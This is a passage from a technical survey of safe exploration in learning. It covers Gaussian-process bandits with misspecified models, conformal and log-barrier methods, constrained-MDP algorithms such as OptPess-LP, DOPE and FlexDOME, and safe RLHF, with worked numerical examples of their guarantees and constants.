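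A model can predict well and still have invalid bounds. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) compares several kernels on a simple system whose unknown part is quadratic. Squared exponential kernels explained about 91% of the variance, but their intervals contained the true value only about 34% of the time. A rougher Matérn kernel predicted less accurately, but its intervals contained the true value 74.5% of the time. A wrong kernel doesn't always cause violations. Tokmak and colleagues' algorithm, which estimates the norm from random functions, stayed safe in a test with a wrong kernel, though they could not guarantee safety in that case.

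Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, measure how wrong a model is by a number ε. They assume that the true function differs by at most ε at every setting from some function with norm B or less. The ordinary confidence bounds are then invalid, because every measurement can be off by up to ε in a way that doesn't average out. If the learner knows ε, it can replace β after t measurements with

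β + ε√(t/λ)

where λ is the noise variance in the GP model. The resulting regret is the usual regret plus a term of order εT√γ. Bogunovic and Krause also prove that regret of order εT is unavoidable in general. Maran and Szepesvári (2026), in *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization*, remove the factor √γ under additional assumptions about the kernel. With ε = 0.05, T = 10,000 and γ = 20, this reduces the extra term from about 2,200 to 500, ignoring constants and logarithms.

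Neither result makes a learner safe. Losing 0.05 of reward per round may be acceptable, but a safety value that is 0.05 past its limit in every round is a violation every time. A total regret of 500 is also compatible with 500 rounds that each lose 1. Bogunovic and Krause's second algorithm, which doesn't require ε as an input, relies on bounds that may be invalid, so it can discard the best action. Their regret proof requires only that a nearly optimal action remain, but an invalid safety bound may already have led to a harmful trial.

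The wider bounds could support a safety check if ε were known. The learner would subtract another ε from the lower bound, because the true function can lie that far below its approximation. With ε = 0.05 and λ = 0.01, 100 measurements add 5 to β. At an untried setting with s(x) = 0.5, this lowers the bound by 2.5, and subtracting ε lowers it by another 0.05, so the learner would rarely certify anything far from its data. A user who doesn't know the function will rarely know ε. For GP priors that are themselves wrong, Bogunovic and Krause leave regret bounds to future work. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (2021) bounds the reward that Thompson sampling and related bandit algorithms lose through a wrong prior, but that bound also concerns reward, not safety.

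### Becoming more cautious after each violation

A learner doesn't need a correct prior if it is allowed to violate the constraint occasionally. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, limit the share of unsafe trials to a target α above zero. Online conformal prediction adjusts the width of prediction intervals according to how often earlier ones were wrong. Their algorithm, SAFE-BOCP, adjusts SafeOpt's β in the same way.

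The algorithm keeps a running number, the excess, and updates it after every trial:

new excess = old excess + η(v − a)

Here v is 1 if the trial was unsafe and 0 if it was safe, η is a step size, and a is slightly below the target α. For a run of T trials that starts with an excess of E,

a = (αT − 1 − (1 − E)/η)/(T − 1)

If the excess is between 0 and 1, the algorithm chooses β so that a normal variable lies within β standard deviations of its mean with probability equal to the excess. For example, an excess of 0.95 gives β = 1.96. β is 0 if the excess is 0 or less, and infinite if it is 1 or more. When β is infinite, the learner may try only settings from the initial safe set.

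With T = 50, α = 0.3, η = 2 and E = 0, a is 0.276. If the first trial is unsafe and the next three are safe, the values change as follows:

| After | Excess | β |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe trial | 1.45 | infinite |
| First safe trial | 0.90 | 1.6 |
| Second safe trial | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Third safe trial | −0.20 | 0 |

The safety proof bounds the number of unsafe trials by counting them. An unsafe trial can occur only while the excess is below 1, so just before the last unsafe trial, the number of earlier ones was below 0.5 + 0.276 × 49 = 14. The total is therefore below 15, or 30% of 50. This bound holds for every constraint function and any kernel, without averaging over environments, but it requires a correct initial safe set and exact measurements of the constraint.

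The argument also requires a ≥ 0, so αT must be greater than 1. This means the target must allow more than one unsafe trial per run, so the method can't be used where a single violation is unacceptable. The guarantee also doesn't limit how bad an unsafe trial can be, since a slight violation and a crash each count as one unsafe trial.

With noisy measurements, the algorithm counts a trial as unsafe unless the measured value exceeds the limit by a margin. For normally distributed noise, 25 trials and a failure probability of 10%, this margin is about 2.6 standard deviations of the noise. The share of unsafe trials then stays within the target with probability at least 90%. Users must know an upper bound on how often large noise values occur, or estimate one from noise samples.

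Zhang and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated problem with exact safety measurements and a length-scale three times too long, averaging over 1,000 experiments of 50 trials each. With a target violation rate of 30%, SAFE-BOCP stayed below the target throughout and found a setting that earned 97.5% of the best possible reward by trial 20. SafeOpt, which aims for no violations, exceeded 30% for much of the run and reached 94.5%. In shorter runs with the correct kernel and a sufficient norm limit, SafeOpt had no violations and reached about 83% of the best reward, compared with 84.5% for SAFE-BOCP with a 10% target. In this example, tolerating violations therefore brings little benefit when the model is correct.

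They also recommended 100 films to each of ten users and counted any rating below 4 out of 5 as unsafe. SAFE-BOCP kept the share of unsafe recommendations within each target, while SafeOpt missed its target of zero. In a simulated chemical reactor with noisy measurements, SAFE-BOCP met its target at every noise level, but SafeOpt met its target only when the noise was large. SafeOpt widens its bounds as noise increases, which happened to compensate for the wrong model.

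### A probability over sampled functions

A more flexible prior can reduce the risk of a wrong one. In *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) let the user choose any basis functions and any distribution for their random weights that a computer can sample from. Such a prior can include functions with sudden jumps, which ordinary GP kernels handle badly.

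After each experiment, the algorithm draws random weights and random measurement noise. It then changes the weights as little as possible so that the resulting function fits the measurements minus the sampled noise. It repeats this many times and uses the lowest and highest values among these functions at each setting as the lower and upper bounds. It then follows SafeOpt's usual steps.

Like the norm estimates from random functions, the guarantee involves two probabilities. With 99.9% confidence, the sampled functions are representative enough that a new function drawn from the same distribution has at least a 90% probability of staying within the bounds at every setting. The 90% figure applies to the real system only if the real function, given the measurements, is also an independent draw from that distribution.

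That distribution generally differs from the Bayesian posterior, as Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose that at some setting the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the noise has standard deviation 1, and a single measurement gives 2. The posterior then has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.71. The sampled functions have mean 2 and standard deviation 1 at that setting, because each equals the measurement minus a noise sample. A user who believes the original prior therefore still has to assume separately that the sampled functions follow the right distribution given the data.

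As in the earlier method for unusual noise, the 90% guarantee applies to each iteration, not to the whole run. Under the standard sampling rule, limiting the total failure probability to 5% over 20 iterations would take roughly 40 times as many sampled functions. In an example with 1,000 settings, that rule already requires 21,338 functions for 90%. A second rule, which first counts how many of the functions determine the bounds, needed 1,877 in total and gave narrower bounds at most settings.

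The algorithm tuned two parameters of a real Furuta pendulum, which balances on a rotating arm, in 20 experiments without a violation. The chosen controller made the pendulum swing much less than the initial one did. Tokmak and colleagues have not yet analyzed what happens if the sampling model is wrong. The density-ratio argument gives a rough estimate that the failure probability per iteration could rise from 10% to 50% if the real function is up to five times as likely to escape the bounds as the model assumes.

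## Can an agent with a known safe policy learn without any violation?

An agent can learn without any violation, with high probability, if the known policy is strictly safe. "Safe" here refers to each policy's expected cost. The agent repeats the known policy until it has enough data to certify others, then moves towards the best policy that satisfies the constraint. The slack, which is the gap between the known policy's expected cost and the limit, determines how long this takes and how much reward the agent loses. The published guarantees are valid but very conservative. In a problem with only five states, the earliest of these algorithms for unknown transitions may have to repeat the safe policy for millions of episodes.

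### The episodic model

An episodic CMDP has S states, A actions and H steps per episode. At step h, taking action a in state s gives a mean reward r_h(s, a) and a mean cost c_h(s, a), both between 0 and 1. The next state is s′ with probability P_h(s′ | s, a). The agent knows the limit τ and the distribution of the first state, but not the rewards, costs or transition probabilities.

Let V_r(π) and V_c(π) be the expected total reward and cost of an episode under policy π. The optimal policy π* solves

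maximize V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ τ

The agent chooses a policy π_k before each of K episodes. With probability at least 1 − δ, all K policies must satisfy V_c(π_k) ≤ τ. Regret is the sum of V_r(π*) − V_r(π_k) over the episodes.

When total cost is limited, the standard way for an agent that knows the model to find the best policy is to solve a linear program. Working backwards from the last step, which is enough without a constraint, fails here because incurring cost in one state reduces the amount allowed in others. The program's unknowns are q_h(s, a), the probability that the agent is in state s at step h and takes action a. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these unknowns. Further linear equations ensure that the probability of being in a state equals the probability of arriving there. Dividing q_h(s, a) by its sum over all actions gives the policy, which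 may choose actions at random.

### OptPess-LP step by step

Liu and colleagues assume that the agent knows a strictly safe policy π⁰ and its expected cost c⁰, so the slack is τ − c⁰. Before each episode, their algorithm OptPess-LP does the following:

1. For each step, state and action, it computes the average observed reward and cost, and how often each next state followed.
2. It computes a margin of error β = √(Z/N), where N is the number of earlier visits to that state and action at that step, and Z = ln(16S²AHK/δ).
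3. It forms a pessimistic cost by adding (1 + HS)β to the average cost.
4. It forms an optimistic reward by adding αβ to the average reward, where α = 1 + HS + 4H(1 + HS)/(τ − c⁰).
5. It computes the total pessimistic cost of π⁰ in the estimated model. If this is at least (τ + c⁰)/2, it plays π⁰.
6. Otherwise, it solves a linear program to find the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is at most τ.

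The factor 1 + HS in the third step covers errors in both the cost and transition estimates. The mean cost of an action may be β higher than the observed average. The probability of each of the S next states may also be off by β, and the cost of the rest of the episode can be as high as H, so transition errors can add up to HSβ. With both margins included, the usual confidence-bound argument shows that every policy that passes the check is safe.

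The threshold in the fifth step is halfway between the safe policy's cost and the limit. When the estimated cost of π⁰ falls below it, at least half of that gap remains for trying other policies.

### How slack enters the regret

With probability at least 1 − δ, according to Liu and colleagues' Theorem 3.1, OptPess-LP has no constraint violation and a regret of at most order

(H³/(τ − c⁰))√(S³AK) + H⁵S³A/min(τ − c⁰, (τ − c⁰)²)

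up to logarithmic factors. The second term includes the reward lost while the agent repeats π⁰. It doesn't grow with K, apart from logarithms. For a slack below 1, halving the slack doubles the first term and quadruples the second.

The first term depends on the slack because the check usually rejects the optimal policy at first. Suppose τ = 5, c⁰ = 3, and the optimal policy has a true cost of 5 but a pessimistic cost of 24. If the pessimistic cost of π⁰ has just fallen to 4, the agent can follow the optimal policy in 5% of episodes and π⁰ in the rest, since 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 24 = 5. Some single policy has the same expected reward and cost as this mixture, so the linear program can find that policy or a better one. Once more data have reduced the optimal policy's pessimistic cost to 6, the agent can follow it in at least 50% of episodes. These percentages would be lower if the slack were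 smaller.

Ordinary optimism relies on the optimal policy being among the candidates. Here the candidates may include only a mixture of the optimal policy and the known safe one, so the reward bonus has to be large enough to make up for the share given to the safe policy. This is why α includes the term 4H(1 + HS)/(τ − c⁰). With ten steps and five states, α is 1,071 when the slack τ − c⁰ is 2 and 4,131 when it is 0.5. A larger bonus leads the agent to spend more episodes on policies that turn out to be worse than they looked.

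### When the safe policy's cost is unknown

Liu and colleagues show that the agent can replace the exact value of c⁰ with any upper bound below τ, and that it can estimate such a bound by running π⁰. It stops these runs when the estimated slack is at least three times the margin of error, then uses the average cost plus that margin as the bound.

Suppose the limit is 5 and the average cost so far is 3.1, with a margin of 0.5. The estimated slack of 1.9 exceeds 1.5, three times the margin, so the agent stops estimating and assumes a cost of 3.6. When the margin is valid, this rule leaves at least half of the true slack, so the regret bound keeps the same order. If every episode costs between 0 and 10, Hoeffding's inequality implies that estimating a slack of 2 this way requires about 4,000 episodes in a run of 10 million with δ = 0.05. The agent still has to know that π⁰ is strictly safe,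 because if its cost were exactly at the limit, the estimation would never end.

### Seven million episodes of caution

The constants in OptPess-LP make its start-up phase far longer than this. Consider an example with five states, two actions, ten steps per episode, τ = 5, c⁰ = 3, δ = 0.05 and 10 million episodes. In this example, the observed costs average exactly 3 and π⁰ follows the same path in every episode, which is the easiest case because each episode adds a visit to every state on the path.

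Z is then 28.1, and the multiplier 1 + HS is 51. After N episodes, the pessimistic cost of π⁰ is

3 + 10 × 51 × √(28.1/N)

After a million episodes this is still 5.7, above the threshold of 4, so the agent cannot certify even the known safe policy. It falls below 4 only after about 7.3 million episodes. If π⁰ instead visited all five states equally often at each step, the phase would take about 36 million episodes, which is longer than the whole run.

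Almost all of the delay comes from not knowing the transitions. If the agent knew them, the multiplier would be 1 instead of 51, and about 2,800 episodes would be enough. The calculation illustrates the constants in the proof, not how long a typical agent needs. The factor HS comes from assuming that every transition estimate is wrong in the worst direction at once, and that each error adds the cost of an entire episode.

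Exploration also begins slowly after the start-up phase. An action the agent has never tried gets a pessimistic cost of about 270 for a single step. With a remaining margin of 1, the agent can take that action at the last step with a probability of at most 0.4%, or about once in 270 episodes. After 100 trials, the permitted probability would rise to about 4%.

### Tighter estimates

Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, implemented OptPess-LP and found that it kept choosing the safe policy for very long periods. Their own algorithm is also optimistic about the transitions. It considers every model that fits the data and selects the policy and model that together give the highest optimistic reward while keeping the pessimistic cost within the limit. A policy that is safe in the chosen model may be unsafe in the real one, so the pessimistic cost includes an allowance for the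 difference.

DOPE's margins for the transition probabilities depend on their variance. If an action in a given state always leads to the same next state, the estimated variance is zero and the margin shrinks in proportion to 1/N instead of 1/√N. In the example with a fixed path, the pessimistic cost of π⁰ would be within the limit after fewer than 100,000 episodes.

Bura and colleagues compared the algorithms in simulations, averaging over 20 runs. In one environment, a wireless base station sends video to a device and can use fast service in at most half the steps on average. The goal is to keep the device's buffer from running empty. The known safe policy used only 20% of the permitted fast service. Neither DOPE nor OptPess-LP violated the constraint. DOPE's regret soon began to grow like a square root, while OptPess-LP's was still growing linearly. An algorithm without the safety requirement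 learned faster than both but violated the constraint substantially. Starting from a less cautious safe policy reduced DOPE's regret slightly.

*Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) further reduces the allowance for transition errors. An error in the transitions matters only if the possible next states differ in future cost. A crude bound on the variance of that cost, summed over an episode of H steps, is H³. But the total cost of an episode is at most H, so Yu and colleagues show that the summed variance is at most 2H². This improves the regret bound of their algorithm, DOPE+, by a factor of √H.

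The following table leaves out constants, logarithms and terms that don't grow with K. The last column uses the example with 10 million episodes, in which no agent can lose more than 100 million.

| Algorithm | Order of start-up episodes | Order of regret | Regret term in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | H⁴S³A/min(slack, slack²) | (H³/slack)√(S³AK) | 25 million |
| DOPE | H⁴S²A/slack² | (H³S/slack)√(AK) | 11 million |
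| DOPE+ | H³S²A/slack² | (H²·⁵S/slack)√(AK) | 3.5 million |
| Lower bound for any algorithm | | H¹·⁵√(SAK) | 0.3 million |

The lower bound comes from problems without a constraint, so it doesn't show whether regret has to grow as the slack shrinks. If the slack is a fixed fraction of the episode length H, the regret bound for DOPE+ has the best possible dependence on H.

Yu and colleagues also found a minor flaw in DOPE's analysis. Its variance-based margins can grow as data arrive, but the proof that the optimization problem stays solvable requires that they never grow. This doesn't make the agent unsafe, because it can return to π⁰ whenever no policy passes the check. Their fix uses wider margins that don't depend on the variance. In the example, this would bring the start-up phase back to about 5 million episodes.

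The improvement in DOPE+ is mainly asymptotic. The main part of its allowance is smaller than the repaired DOPE's only when episodes are longer than 16 steps. Another part has a constant of 10,000H²S² and, in the example, still adds about 1,400 to the pessimistic cost of each step after 10 million visits. With a limit of 5 for the whole episode, the agent would never leave the safe policy. In a simulation with three states, 30 steps and 200,000 episodes, DOPE+ had lower regret than DOPE and no violations. The simulation probably used smaller constants than the proof, because with the proof's constants this second part would exceed 100,000 per step.

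These algorithms store a separate estimate for every state and action, which is impractical in large environments. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) extends the approach to models that are linear in a set of features. It proves zero violation and regret that grows more slowly than K, and the agent uses the known safe policy only a logarithmic number of times.

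### If the transitions are known

Zheng and Ratliff assume that the transitions are known, which removes the most troublesome source of uncertainty. For example, how a rover moves may be known in advance even if the dangerous places are not. Their algorithm, C-UCRL, applies to a process that never restarts and limits each policy's long-run average cost.

C-UCRL works in phases. In phase k, it plays the baseline for h steps, updates its bounds on rewards and costs, and solves a linear program with optimistic rewards and pessimistic costs. It then plays the resulting policy for (k − 1)h steps. With h = 100, the first 140 phases last 987,000 steps, and C-UCRL plays the baseline for 14,000 of them, or 1.4%.

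With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy satisfies the constraint, and regret over T steps is of order T^(3/4), up to a logarithmic factor. For a million steps this is about 32,000 before constants, compared with 1,000 for √T. The rate is slower because the schedule collects only about √T steps of data from the baseline. If the agent can rely on no other data, its estimates have errors of order T^(−1/4), and losing that much in each of T steps adds up to T^(3/4).

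The theorem assumes that the first linear program has a solution, but if the baseline phase is too short, every policy's pessimistic cost may exceed the limit. In practice, Zheng and Ratliff run the baseline until its pessimistic cost is within the limit. They do not prove that the first program is solvable and leave this to future work. OptPess-LP and DOPE handle this case explicitly and also learn the transitions, but this requires much larger margins.

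### Staying inside the limit with a barrier

A different approach starts at a safe policy and improves it in small steps without ever building a model of the environment. Ni and Kamgarpour (2025), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, apply it to policies with adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network. Let V₀(θ) be the policy's expected reward and Vᵢ(θ) its margin for constraint i, which must not fall below zero. Rewards and costs further in the future count less, by a discount factor γ per step. The agent maximizes

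B(θ) = V₀(θ) + η[log V₁(θ) + ... + log V_m(θ)]

The logarithm falls to minus infinity as a margin approaches zero, which creates a barrier at the limit. The gradient of B weights the direction that increases margin i by η/Vᵢ(θ). With η = 0.1, this weight is 0.1 when the margin is 1 and 10 when the margin is 0.01.

Suppose there is a single parameter θ, the reward is θ and the margin is 1 − θ. The best safe choice is θ = 1, but B is highest at θ = 1 − η. With η = 0.1, the agent stops at 0.9 and gives up 0.1 in reward. A smaller η brings the agent closer to both the optimum and the limit.

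A large step could still jump over the barrier and violate a constraint, so the agent restricts its step size. It estimates the margins and gradients from sample runs of its current policy, then sets the step size from a lower confidence bound on each margin and an upper bound on how fast the margin can change. Steps become shorter near the limit, and no single step can cross it if the bounds hold.

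The safety proof requires a known starting policy with positive margins and action probabilities that change smoothly with θ. It also requires that, near the limit, some direction increases all the nearly exhausted margins at a rate of at least ℓ. Without such a direction, the agent can come within about e^(−1/η) of the limit, or 0.000000002 for η = 0.05. The number of samples it needs for an accurate gradient grows with the inverse fourth power of the margin, so learning would practically stop.

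Two further assumptions ensure that the agent finds a nearly optimal policy. The policy must stay random enough to explore, which common parameterizations fail to do as they approach a deterministic policy. The class of policies must also be rich enough to represent a good one. Otherwise, some loss remains however long the agent learns.

Under these assumptions, Ni and Kamgarpour prove that all policies during learning are safe with high probability and that the last one is within about ε of the optimum after order ε⁻⁶ samples. The agent needs about ε⁻² steps, with about ε⁻⁴ samples per step. Each step takes that many because, near the limit, small errors in the denominator of η/Vᵢ(θ) have large effects, so the agent must estimate each margin to within about ε². Halving ε therefore multiplies the number of samples by 64. By comparison, a regret of order √K brings the average loss per episode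 down to ε after about ε⁻² episodes, although that bound also grows with the number of states.

A comparable method needs only ε⁻⁴ samples, a hundredth as many for ε = 0.1, but it guarantees zero violation only on average. Ni and Kamgarpour leave open whether safety during learning requires the extra samples. Their full bound also contains the factor (1 − γ)^(−10−12m), where m is the number of constraints. For one constraint and γ = 0.9, this factor alone is 10²². Their evidence for practical use comes from an experiment in a small grid world, where the algorithm stayed safe without manual tuning of the step size. Two competing methods also stayed safe, but only after such tuning.

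### Learning from human preferences

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the log barrier to language models trained on human judgments. Evaluators say which of two responses is more helpful or more harmless, and whether a single response meets a threshold for harmlessness. The policy has to meet the threshold on average, so individual responses can still be harmful.

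The algorithm, ZO-LBPG, estimates gradients by changing the policy's parameters slightly in random directions and asking evaluators to compare the results. People see the responses these altered policies produce, and an altered policy could be unsafe even if the current one is safe. Chen and colleagues therefore require the altered policies to satisfy the constraints too. They prove that the current policy satisfies the constraints by at least a certain margin, and they keep the changes small enough to use up at most half of that margin.

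Noisy judgments make small changes hard to detect. To reduce the noise, the algorithm generates both responses in a pair with the same random seed. The responses are then identical until the two policies choose different words. The algorithm also uses a new random direction for each pair. The average over many pairs is then accurate enough to certify an individual step, which a single shared direction would not allow.

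The proof requires a safe starting model, Ni and Kamgarpour's other assumptions, and a known formula that relates differences in quality to the probability of each judgment. For a policy with d parameters, the algorithm needs on the order of ε⁻⁶ + d³ε⁻⁵ responses and ε⁻⁸ + d⁵ε⁻⁷ human judgments. Chen and colleagues emphasize that the terms with the highest powers of 1/ε don't depend on d. But with eight parameters and ε = 0.1, the d⁵ε⁻⁷ term alone is about 330 billion judgments, ignoring constant factors.

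The experiments compared ZO-LBPG with a method that adjusts a penalty whenever the policy violates a constraint. The first test was a simulated problem with six states, three actions and three constraints. The second test trained eight parameters attached to a language model with 3 billion parameters, using other models to simulate the evaluators.

| | ZO-LBPG | Penalty method |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated problem: share of unsafe policies | 0% | 67–69% |
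| Language model: share of policies with a negative estimated margin | 0% | 43.5% |
| Language model: lowest estimated margin | +0.025 | −0.51 |
| Language model: final helpfulness (2.39 at the start) | 2.74 | 2.94 |

Every altered policy that ZO-LBPG used to estimate gradients was safe in both tests. But even with eight parameters, each language model run used up to about 157 million simulated judgments, far more than a developer could collect from people.

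## How many violations are needed when no safe policy is known?

No algorithm can guarantee that an agent that knows no safe policy will satisfy the constraint in its first episode, but an algorithm can limit the total violation over the run. If the constraint applies to the expected cost of an episode and some strictly safe policy exists, the total can stay below a constant however long the agent learns, although the proven constants are enormous. If the constraint applies to every step, the total must grow with the square root of the number of episodes in the worst case.

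### Optimism about cost

In 2020, Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta analyzed algorithms for CMDPs that are optimistic about cost as well as reward. One of these algorithms solves a linear program before each episode, like OptPess-LP, but uses the lower confidence bound on each cost instead of the upper one. Suppose the limit is 5 and the confidence bounds put a policy's cost between 4 and 8. OptPess-LP would reject this policy, but the optimistic agent may follow it. If it does and the true cost is 7, it exceeds the limit by 2.

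In return, the agent needs no safe policy to start from. As long as the bounds are valid, every safe policy's optimistic cost is within the limit, so the best safe policy is always among the candidates. A candidate policy's true cost can exceed the limit by at most the width of its confidence interval, and following the policy narrows that interval. The width shrinks in proportion to 1/√N after N visits, and 1 + 1/√2 + ... + 1/√K is about 2√K, so the total violation over K episodes is of order √K.

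Liu and colleagues' comparison of algorithms lists regret and total violation as both of order H²√(S³AK), up to logarithms, for S states, A actions, H steps per episode and K episodes. With five states, two actions, ten steps and 10 million episodes, this is 5 million, or 0.5 per episode, ignoring constants and logarithms. Over 40 million episodes, the total doubles to 10 million and the average falls to 0.25. The agent's policies therefore become safer on average, but the total violation has no upper limit.

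### A price on cost

Linear programs become expensive in large problems, so practitioners often prefer primal-dual algorithms, which replace the limit with a price λ on each unit of cost. The agent works with the Lagrangian

L(π, λ) = V_r(π) + λ(τ − V_c(π))

where V_r(π) and V_c(π) are the policy's expected reward and cost, and τ is the limit. For a fixed price, finding the best policy is an ordinary problem without a constraint, because the agent can subtract λ times the cost from the reward at each step and work backwards from the last one. After each episode, it adjusts the price:

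new λ = max(0, λ + η(V_c(π) − τ))

Primal-dual methods treat the policy as the primal variable and the Lagrange multiplier on the constraint as the dual variable. The multiplier is updated with step size η, rising if the policy's cost is above the limit and falling if it is below. Some versions switch immediately to the best policy for the current multiplier. Others change the policy gradually, by making actions with a high value under that multiplier more likely.

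Suppose the agent can choose between policy A, with a reward of 8.6 and a cost of 7, and policy B, with a reward of 5 and a cost of 3. The cost limit is 5, so the best safe choice is to toss a coin between them before each episode, for an expected reward of 6.8. A Lagrange multiplier sets the penalty per unit of cost. After subtracting the penalty, policy A has the higher reward when the multiplier is below 0.9, and policy B does when it is above 0.9. With a step size of 0.1 and an initial multiplier of 0, the agent follows A for five episodes while the multiplier rises to 1.0. It then follows B for one episode, which lowers the multiplier to 0.8, and alternates between A and B forever after. The multiplier stays close to the correct value of 0.9 and the average cost approaches 5, but the agent still follows the unsafe policy A every second episode.

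### A margin that shrinks over time

Liu and colleagues' second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, keeps the total violation below a constant by adding a safety margin to the cost. Before episode k, it computes optimistic estimates of rewards and costs and finds the best policy for the current Lagrange multiplier, which sets how heavily costs count against rewards. It then updates the multiplier as if the policy's cost were ε_k higher than estimated, where ε_k shrinks roughly as 1/√k. The multiplier therefore rises even when the estimated cost is exactly at the limit, which pushes later policies towards lower costs.

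The proof adds up the price updates. Each update raises λ by at least the estimated cost plus the margin minus the limit, so

total violation ≤ total underestimation of cost + final λ − sum of the margins

The first two terms on the right grow at most as √K, up to logarithms, and the algorithm's margins are large enough to cancel this growth, leaving a constant that doesn't depend on K. The regret has the same leading order as for OptPess-LP.

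The agent doesn't need to know a strictly safe policy, but it must know the cost c⁰ of one. For example, an engineer might know from a similar machine that an expected cost of 3 is achievable, but not which policy achieves it on this one. The algorithm uses the slack τ − c⁰ to scale the penalty on cost.

The constant is very large. The earlier example has five states, two actions, ten steps, a limit of 5, a slack of 2 and δ = 0.05. After a million episodes, the margin is still about 42, although no episode can have an expected cost above 10. The margin falls to half the slack, where the main part of the proof begins, only after about 2.2 billion episodes. The bound includes the largest possible violation, 5, for each of these episodes, so it exceeds 11 billion. It therefore gives no information about a run of 10 million episodes, in which the total violation cannot exceed 50 million.

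### Violations that cannot cancel

Liu and colleagues bound the net violation, which is 0 for an agent that alternates between costs of 7 and 3, because safe episodes offset unsafe ones. The strong violation counts only the excesses:

strong violation = sum over episodes of max(0, V_c(π_k) − τ)

Over 1,000 such episodes, 500 exceed the limit by 2 each, so the strong violation is 1,000. Strong regret similarly sums only over episodes that earn less than the best safe policy. Policy A earns 1.8 more than it and policy B earns 1.8 less, so the net regret is also 0, but the strong regret is 900.

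Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, point out that if a drone crashes into a wall, flying too cautiously in the next episode doesn't make up for it. The linear programming algorithm already has a √K bound on strong violation, which doesn't let safe episodes cancel unsafe ones, because the width of the confidence interval limits the excess in each episode separately. Earlier bounds for primal-dual algorithms allowed cancellation, partly because the policies oscillate around the best one.

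In the example, the oscillation occurs because A and B are equally good at the correct price of 0.9. The price alone can't tell the agent to toss a coin. Müller and colleagues therefore add two terms to the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) + w × (entropy of the policy + λ²/2)

The entropy term rewards the agent for choosing at random, so a mixture of A and B now scores higher than either policy alone. The λ² term pulls λ towards zero, which reduces its oscillations. The modified problem has a single solution, and with suitable step sizes the agent converges to it instead of circling it.

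That solution differs slightly from the original one. With w = 0.1, the agent in the example settles on following A in about 52.2% of episodes, for an expected cost of 5.09. The small excess is needed to offset the pull of the Lagrange multiplier towards zero. Over 1,000 episodes, it adds up to a strong violation of about 90 instead of 1,000. A smaller w would reduce the excess further but slow down learning, because each update reduces the agent's distance from the solution by a factor that depends on ηw.

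Müller and colleagues combine this method with optimistic estimates and prove that both strong regret and strong violation grow more slowly than K, for any number of constraints. They assume that a strictly safe policy exists, but the agent doesn't have to know it. But both bounds are of order K^0.93, which is about 3.2 million for 10 million episodes, compared with about 3,200 for √K. In their simulations of small environments, strong regret and violation grew more slowly than K with the added terms but not without them.

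### FlexDOME

*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) introduces FlexDOME, an algorithm that combines a shrinking margin with a modified Lagrangian. Its strong violation is constant up to logarithmic factors, and its strong regret is of order K^(5/6).

Liu and colleagues' proof doesn't carry over, because it only requires the margins to match the errors in total. Suppose the errors in two episodes are 3 and 1, and the margin is 2 in both. The totals are equal, but the first episode violates the constraint by 1, and the second episode's surplus can't make up for it. Zuo and colleagues therefore choose margins that shrink no faster than the errors. From some episode onwards, the margin is larger than the error, and violations stop.

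The errors come from three sources: the policy has not yet reached the solution of the modified problem, that solution is slightly off, and the estimates are noisy. The errors that shrink most slowly do so as k^(−1/6), so the margin must shrink that slowly too. After a million episodes, it is still about a tenth of its initial size, whereas a margin proportional to 1/√k would have fallen to a thousandth. The agent loses reward in proportion to the margin, and summing k^(−1/6) over K episodes gives the regret of order K^(5/6).

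Zuo and colleagues compare FlexDOME with other algorithms. The numbers in brackets are for 10 million episodes, without constants and logarithms.

| Algorithm | Strong regret | Strong violation | Proof that the latest policy converges |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPD-PO and OMDPD | √K (3,200) | √K (3,200) | No |
| Müller and colleagues' algorithm | K^0.93 (3.2 million) | K^0.93 (3.2 million) | Yes |
| UOpt-RPGPD | K^(6/7) (1 million) | K^(6/7) (1 million) | Yes |
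| FlexDOME | K^(5/6) (680,000) | constant | Yes |

The last column matters to someone who stops training and keeps using the latest policy. Without a proof for the latest policy, the theory covers only an average over all policies so far, and the latest one may be unsafe. After order ε⁻⁴ log(1/ε) episodes with fixed settings chosen for a target accuracy ε, FlexDOME's latest policy is within about ε of the best reward and has no violation.

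FlexDOME assumes that a strictly safe policy exists. The policy can be unknown, but the algorithm requires a positive lower bound on the slack because it caps the Lagrange multiplier at 4H divided by the slack. It also works when the constraint limit is unknown, as long as the agent sees noisy measurements of it.

The constant is again a weakness, because the proof allows the largest possible violation until the margin has fallen to half the slack, and the number of episodes this takes grows as H⁹ times further factors. For ten steps, H⁹ alone is a billion. Zuo and colleagues multiplied the margin by 0.00001 in their experiments to speed up learning. With 20 states, five actions and five steps, FlexDOME then kept violations near zero, while UOpt-RPGPD and a standard primal-dual algorithm oscillated and accumulated violations when the limit was noisy. With a fixed limit, FlexDOME remained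 safer but had slightly more regret than UOpt-RPGPD. Removing the extra terms from the Lagrangian brought the oscillations back. These results support the design, but they don't test the margin for which the theorem holds.

### A safe policy at the end of learning

Some users care mainly about the policy they receive at the end. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, ask how many episodes an agent needs to find a policy whose reward is within ε of the best. Under relaxed feasibility, the returned policy may exceed the cost limit by up to ε. Under strict feasibility, it may not exceed the limit at all. Up to logarithms, their algorithm needs

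- SAH³/ε² episodes under relaxed feasibility
- SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) episodes under strict feasibility

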